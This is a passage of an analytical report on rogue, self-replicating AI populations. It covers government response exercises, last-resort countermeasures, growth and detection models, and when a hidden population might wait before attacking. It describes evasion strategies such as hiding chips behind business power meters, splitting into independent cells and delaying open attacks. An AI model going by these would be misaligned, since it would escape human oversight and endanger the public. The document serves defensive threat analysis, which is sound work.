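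The best response depended on who had attacked. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

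Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But the players doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown. They wanted a way to identify compromised systems, track them and turn them off, and said the United States had not planned for this or built the capability. Private companies would have much of the necessary information and expertise.

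RAND wrote the week-long wait for attribution into the exercise's script, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. In the real break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face took about nine days to identify the agents, even with server records from both ends. The exercise also started with a deadly attack that nobody could ignore, whereas a population quietly gathering resources would give officials much less reason to meet.

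### Three responses of last resort

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe, governments might consider measures that would themselves do enormous damage. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, assesses three such measures that the United States could conceivably attempt alone at short notice.

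Defenders' most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the explosions might destroy the power grid that people depend on but leave the data centres intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

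Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but a complete shutdown is probably impossible. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. The United States might find it easier to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But Vermeer doubts that this would stop a capable AI from communicating. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

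The third option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. One kind would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down and delete the rogue copies. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. The hunters could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines. But restrictions tight enough to keep the hunters under human control might also make them too weak to succeed, and a hunter under looser restrictions could become a second rogue AI.

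Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, and that it is therefore very important to plan with other countries beforehand and to prevent such a crisis altogether. This conclusion applies to the worst case, and the paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those measures would do far less harm and could still work against a population confined to a few known sites.

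## Whether a population could become dangerous before it is stopped

One hopeful argument holds that the growth of a rogue AI population limits itself. It has four premises:

1. Size: a population needs a lot of computing power, money or human help to cause a catastrophe.
2. Footprint: a population that gathers those resources leaves a large footprint.
3. Detection: someone recognises the footprint before the population does catastrophic harm.
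4. Suppression: people then remove the population, or stop its growth, in time.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the argument would have a 41% chance of holding, and at 90% each it would have a 66% chance. Even if a premise were false, catastrophe wouldn't be certain, because the agents might run out of money or never attempt anything so harmful.

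### The 2024 debate

People have argued about these premises since at least May 2024, when Segerie (2024) warned that AI safety researchers were neglecting self-copying AI. The post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and treated income as a key variable. If a chip costs $1 an hour to rent, an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for copies of itself. The number of copies would grow exponentially and then probably level off, but natural selection would keep favouring those that survived best. The post put the chance of a gradual loss of control at 60% if such agents could also adapt, hide and resist shutdown.

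Critics in the comments found this unconvincing for AIs of roughly human ability. The agents would operate at the edges of society, constantly evading people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far fewer chips. A larger population could do more work but would also be easier to detect and shut down. One critic thought it would be hard to stop the agents' crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for chips. Critics worried more about AIs that companies and governments deliberately deploy for sensitive work.

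The main reply was that a population might operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each able to handle its own security. Insurgencies and hacker networks have been hard to eliminate even when governments spent heavily to fight them. But the person who made this argument expected that the world could limit the agents' share of chips, and did not claim that the agents could get 5% of the total or take over with these skills alone.

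The two sides therefore disagreed less than they seemed to, since rogue agents could be both hard to eliminate, as one side argued, and too weak to matter, as the other did. However, a small share of the world's chips can still be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced chips, of which 5% would be about a million, and 20,000 would be only 0.1%.

#### Whether the agents must keep up with AI companies

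The critics' point about keeping pace depends on how fast the companies progress. A training run isn't worth starting if it would take so long that a later run, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. Parshall calculates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress, but about two years under a treaty that slowed research.

Parshall's cluster of 20,000 H100s could do a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. Finishing the same run in four and a half months would take about 107,000 H100s. A slowdown that gave a rogue population two years instead of four and a half months could therefore cut the number of chips it needed to train a competitive model by about four-fifths.

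Critics replied that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also cut off most rogue agents. The other side thought cutting off rogue agents would be harder than slowing down companies, because companies have employees and offices that governments can find.

### How much computing power is dangerous

Nobody has measured the point at which a rogue population becomes dangerous, and guesses vary widely among proposals for international AI agreements. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one would start monitoring or licensing at 16 H100s, and two others would start at speeds equal to roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s. Those two would also ban anything faster than about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. The limits are meant to stop companies and states from developing dangerous models, so they are only a loose guide to what a population could do with a model it already had.

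The premise that a rogue population must be large to be dangerous is weakest for harm that depends on access. A single agent with control over a power grid's computers could do more damage than a thousand agents sending scam emails. The premise is stronger for plans that require a lot of work, such as breaking into many well-defended networks at once or building an industry that could run without people.

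#### A minimum size for growth

Size could also matter because agents achieve more together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members cooperate to take over more computers. In each round, the population changes by

N × (κp − μ),

where N is the number of agents, p is the chance that their joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost. Larger groups succeed more often:

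p = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much extra agents help.

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to replace their losses, so their numbers shrink. With β at 0.035, doubling the population cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Even with this small effect, a population above about 463 agents would grow. If β were twice as large, that threshold would fall to about 86.

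No one knows the real value of β for this kind of task. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for teams of up to 16 agents. Finding that a small team can't spread therefore doesn't show that a large one couldn't.

The model assumes that populations of every size lose the same share of agents, so it leaves out the main idea behind self-limiting growth, which is that larger populations lose a larger share. Suppose instead that each success doubles the population, and that losses start at 20% a round and rise by one percentage point for every 1,000 agents. The population then grows only between about 570 and 7,400 agents, and shrinks if it gets any larger. If losses rise ten times as steeply, it can't grow at any size. Growth can limit itself, but this protects people only if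 the upper limit is below the size at which the population becomes dangerous.

### More capability from each chip

As AI improves, a population can do more with the same number of chips, which weakens both the size and footprint premises. Parshall uses an estimate that better methods currently cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that takes 20,000 H100s today would take 1,000 in 2.7 years and 16 in 6.5 years. The estimate is for training, though, and the efficiency of running models may improve faster or slower.

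Better hardware also shrinks the footprint, but by less. A newer Nvidia server with eight B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kW including cooling, compared with 26 kW for 16 H100s.

Defenders also benefit from progress in AI. If companies use better models to fix their software, an agent that could break into most networks in 2026 might get into very few in 2029. The number of chips a rogue population needs to become dangerous would fall only if progress helped attackers more than defenders. Attackers are most likely to gain this advantage against organisations that are slow to update their systems, such as some hospitals and public agencies.

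### Large footprints in small pieces

A population's total footprint can be large even if no single observer sees much of it. Its chips could be spread across many cloud accounts, hijacked servers or buildings, and many companies would each hold only some of the records.

Spreading out also gives defenders more chances to find one of the sites. Parshall considers chips hidden behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the chips do. About 235,000 US sites could hide 16 H100s each. If 130 of them did, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

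Each extra site also needs a host who lets the equipment in, which adds another possible witness. But no such inspections exist today, and the calculation assumes that an inspector never overlooks hidden chips. Finding one site also wouldn't expose the others unless it held records that helped locate them.

Some very large sites might also escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A rogue population would probably struggle to hide a site that large without help from a state or a large company.

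### Whether defenders would have enough time

Air and colleagues warn that a population spread over many machines has no single off switch. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle what should happen after detection, so their findings support the detection premise but not the suppression premise.

However, defenders may not have to remove every copy. They could meet the suppression premise by keeping the population below the danger threshold, even if some cells survived for years. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, cutting a population below its critical size would also make the rest shrink, as long as the agents had not become more capable in the meantime.

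Suppose the danger threshold is D, the population doubles every T days, and defenders take R days to go from noticing it to stopping its growth. They succeed only if they notice it before it reaches a size of

D ÷ 2^(R/T).

The table shows this limit in H100-equivalents for a danger threshold of 20,000. Nine days is how long OpenAI and Hugging Face took to identify the agents in the July break-in. 94 days is how long outsiders took to explain the German wiki posts, and 19 months is the time between the first sighting of the Aisuru botnet and its takedown.

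| Time from noticing to stopping growth | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 10,700 | 18,800 |
| 30 days | 2,500 | 16,200 |
| 94 days | 30 | 10,400 |
| 19 months | Less than 1 | 360 |

A danger threshold of 1,000 would divide every limit by 20. A delay like the one for Aisuru would be far too long to stop the faster population before it became dangerous. But that population would also need to find thousands of chips within weeks, which may be harder than avoiding detection.

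### What takeover stories assume

Several writers have published stories in which an AI escapes and threatens or defeats humanity. These stories help readers see which assumptions lead to which outcome, but they aren't evidence about the four premises, because each author decides whether anyone notices the AI and how well people respond.

In one story, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed while other copies keep improving at the company that made it. The escaped copies don't need a large training cluster because the company is paying for one. In another, an AI called Clippy hijacks a billion devices and becomes far more capable by training across them. The story assumes that the AI can overcome the memory limits and slow connections that make most hijacked devices nearly useless for large models.

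In a third story, the developer detects the escape of an AI called ALICE and announces it immediately but fails to suppress it, and within days ALICE is threatening infrastructure and making demands of the US president. In a fourth, some weak agents leak onto the internet and cause disruption, but shortages of data and computing power hold back AI progress, and the agents play only a minor part in what follows.

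The U3 story points to a gap in the self-limiting argument, because an AI inside a company can use the company's resources. The critics in 2024 had the same worry.

### Staying small, growing slowly or growing quickly

A population that stayed small would leave the fewest traces, but chance events could easily wipe it out, and it would need access or unusual skill to do serious harm. It could still become more capable by switching to newer open-weight models. At the rate of improvement Parshall uses, 16 H100s could do as much after three years as about 430 can today.

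Slow growth would look more like the expansion of an ordinary business. But a population that doubled every 100 days would take 2.8 years to grow from 16 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, and defenders could detect it at any point during that time.

If the population doubled every 10 days, the same growth would take 103 days. A fast population would gain the most from slow investigations, but its sudden demand for money and chips would be the easiest to notice. It would also have little time to learn from failed copies before defenders learned from them too.

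#### When waiting pays

A hidden population would also face a decision about when to act openly. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied a similar choice for governments. Suppose a government knows of a secret flaw in a rival's computers. Using the flaw may reveal it, but if the government waits, someone may find and fix the flaw first. The model has three main ingredients:

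- stealth, the chance that the flaw will still be usable next year if the government uses it now
- persistence, the chance that it will still be usable next year if the government doesn't use it now
- stakes, how much the government would gain by using it now

The government knows today's stakes and how often stakes of each size occur, but not when the next important occasion will come. Its best policy is to use the flaw whenever the stakes reach some threshold. The value of a policy is

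V = qG ÷ [1 − wP + qw(P − S)],

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, P is persistence and S is stealth. The discount factor w is 0.9, so a gain next year counts for 10% less than the same gain now.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a die.

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest roll worth acting on |
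|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 40% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |

A government has more reason to wait when persistence is high, because the flaw will probably still be there later, and more reason to act now when stealth is high, because it can probably use the flaw again. Waiting is also more worthwhile when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. For example, if the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a government with 80% persistence and 40% stealth should act on a roll of 4 or more, rather than 3 or more.

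The paper's case studies fit the model only loosely. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was low. That and the high stakes favoured using it early, as its makers did. In 2010, China stopped exporting rare-earth metals to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the export halt for something more important. Because they judged the stakes after the fact, the cases illustrate the model but don't really test it.

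A rogue population would risk its secrecy by attacking openly. Such an attack would have very low stealth, because people would start looking for the attackers everywhere. Under the model, waiting would be the better choice if the population expected to stay hidden and thought that a much better opportunity might come. A lack of attacks is therefore weak evidence that no hidden population exists. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

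Growth would make waiting even more attractive. The flaw in the model stays the same size, but a population that doubled every 100 days would be 12.6 times larger after a year. Even if it had only a 10% chance of staying hidden that long, waiting would increase its expected size.

#### Pressures against waiting

A waiting population's models may become outdated. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents released a year later could handle tasks eight times as long.

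The recent growth rates Parshall uses imply that AI companies' effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more and better chips, grows about 14-fold a year. A population that kept its old methods would have to double every 95 days to stay the same size relative to the companies. It could switch to a newer open-weight model, but the new agents might not share the old ones' goals.

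Defenders also improve. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for unknown flaws, each flaw is less likely to stay secret, so whoever holds one should use it sooner. In the older data they cite, people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers over three years, so an unused flaw was very likely to stay secret. AI models that find flaws quickly would make that less likely.

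Better defences could therefore push a population to act earlier. That would probably help defenders if the population was still small, because the attack would do less harm and reveal a threat that might otherwise have kept growing. But it could be disastrous if the population had already passed the danger threshold and was only waiting for better odds.

These arguments assume that the population can make and follow a plan. The agents in the 2026 incidents mostly pursued short-term goals. Separate cells might also disagree on when to act, and one that acted too early could expose the rest.

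### Three sizes compared

The table applies the evidence to populations running on 16, 1,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents. It uses the rental prices that Air and colleagues found and assumes two chips per copy of a mid-sized model. The last row adapts Parshall's calculation to chips hidden in groups of 16 at ordinary US businesses, and gives the number of random inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years.

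| | 16 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a mid-sized model | 8 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Cost of renting the chips for a year | $350,000–560,000 | $22–35 million | $440–700 million |
| Inspections needed each year | 112,000 | 5,500 | 280 |

#### 16 H100-equivalents

Size alone would probably not reveal a population this small, and its behaviour would be a better clue. A commenter in the 2024 debate said they had rented 24 H100s the week before without an identity check, and a small company could afford the yearly cost. Finding the chips through random inspections would take almost four times as many visits as the US workplace safety agency makes.

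The argument that a population this small is safe depends mainly on how little work it can do. Eight copies of a mid-sized model probably couldn't do enough work to cause a catastrophe today. But better models would weaken the argument most at this size, because the population could become more capable without becoming easier to detect.

#### 1,000 H100-equivalents

All four premises are in doubt at this size. Five hundred agents working around the clock could carry out many attacks or frauds at once, but nobody knows whether they could cause a catastrophe. Satellites are little help in finding a single cluster of this size. Figures from Koopmanschap and Barten imply that roughly 1,300 to 30,000 known data centres are at least as large as one with 1,000, so the cluster's size would not make it stand out.

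Money and human contacts are more promising sources of evidence. If the population rented chips, its customers, victims and suppliers could report it, and if it stole them, hundreds of owners might notice. Judging by the record of botnets and fraud, somebody would probably notice part of the population but might treat it as ordinary crime and leave the rest running.

#### 20,000 H100-equivalents

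The footprint and detection premises are strongest here. Renting 20,000 chips would cost at least about as much as North Korea's remote workers earn. A single cluster would be large enough for satellites to detect, and only about fifty US industrial sites use enough electricity to hide its power use behind their own meters, according to Parshall. If the population split the chips into groups of 16, it would have 1,250 sites to maintain.

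Training a new model at one site would add another clue, a regular pattern in the site's power use. The pattern arises because the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this pattern and that hiding it is expensive. Someone has to install the meter first, so the method is better for checking known data centres than for finding secret ones.

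A population that only ran existing models would not produce that pattern, and it could spread its 10,000 copies across many countries. Defenders would very likely have noticed some of the copies by then, but might not know how many there were. A population that doubled every 10 days would grow from 1,000 H100-equivalents to 20,000 in 43 days, so defenders who first understood the problem at 1,000 would have about six weeks to act before it reached 20,000.
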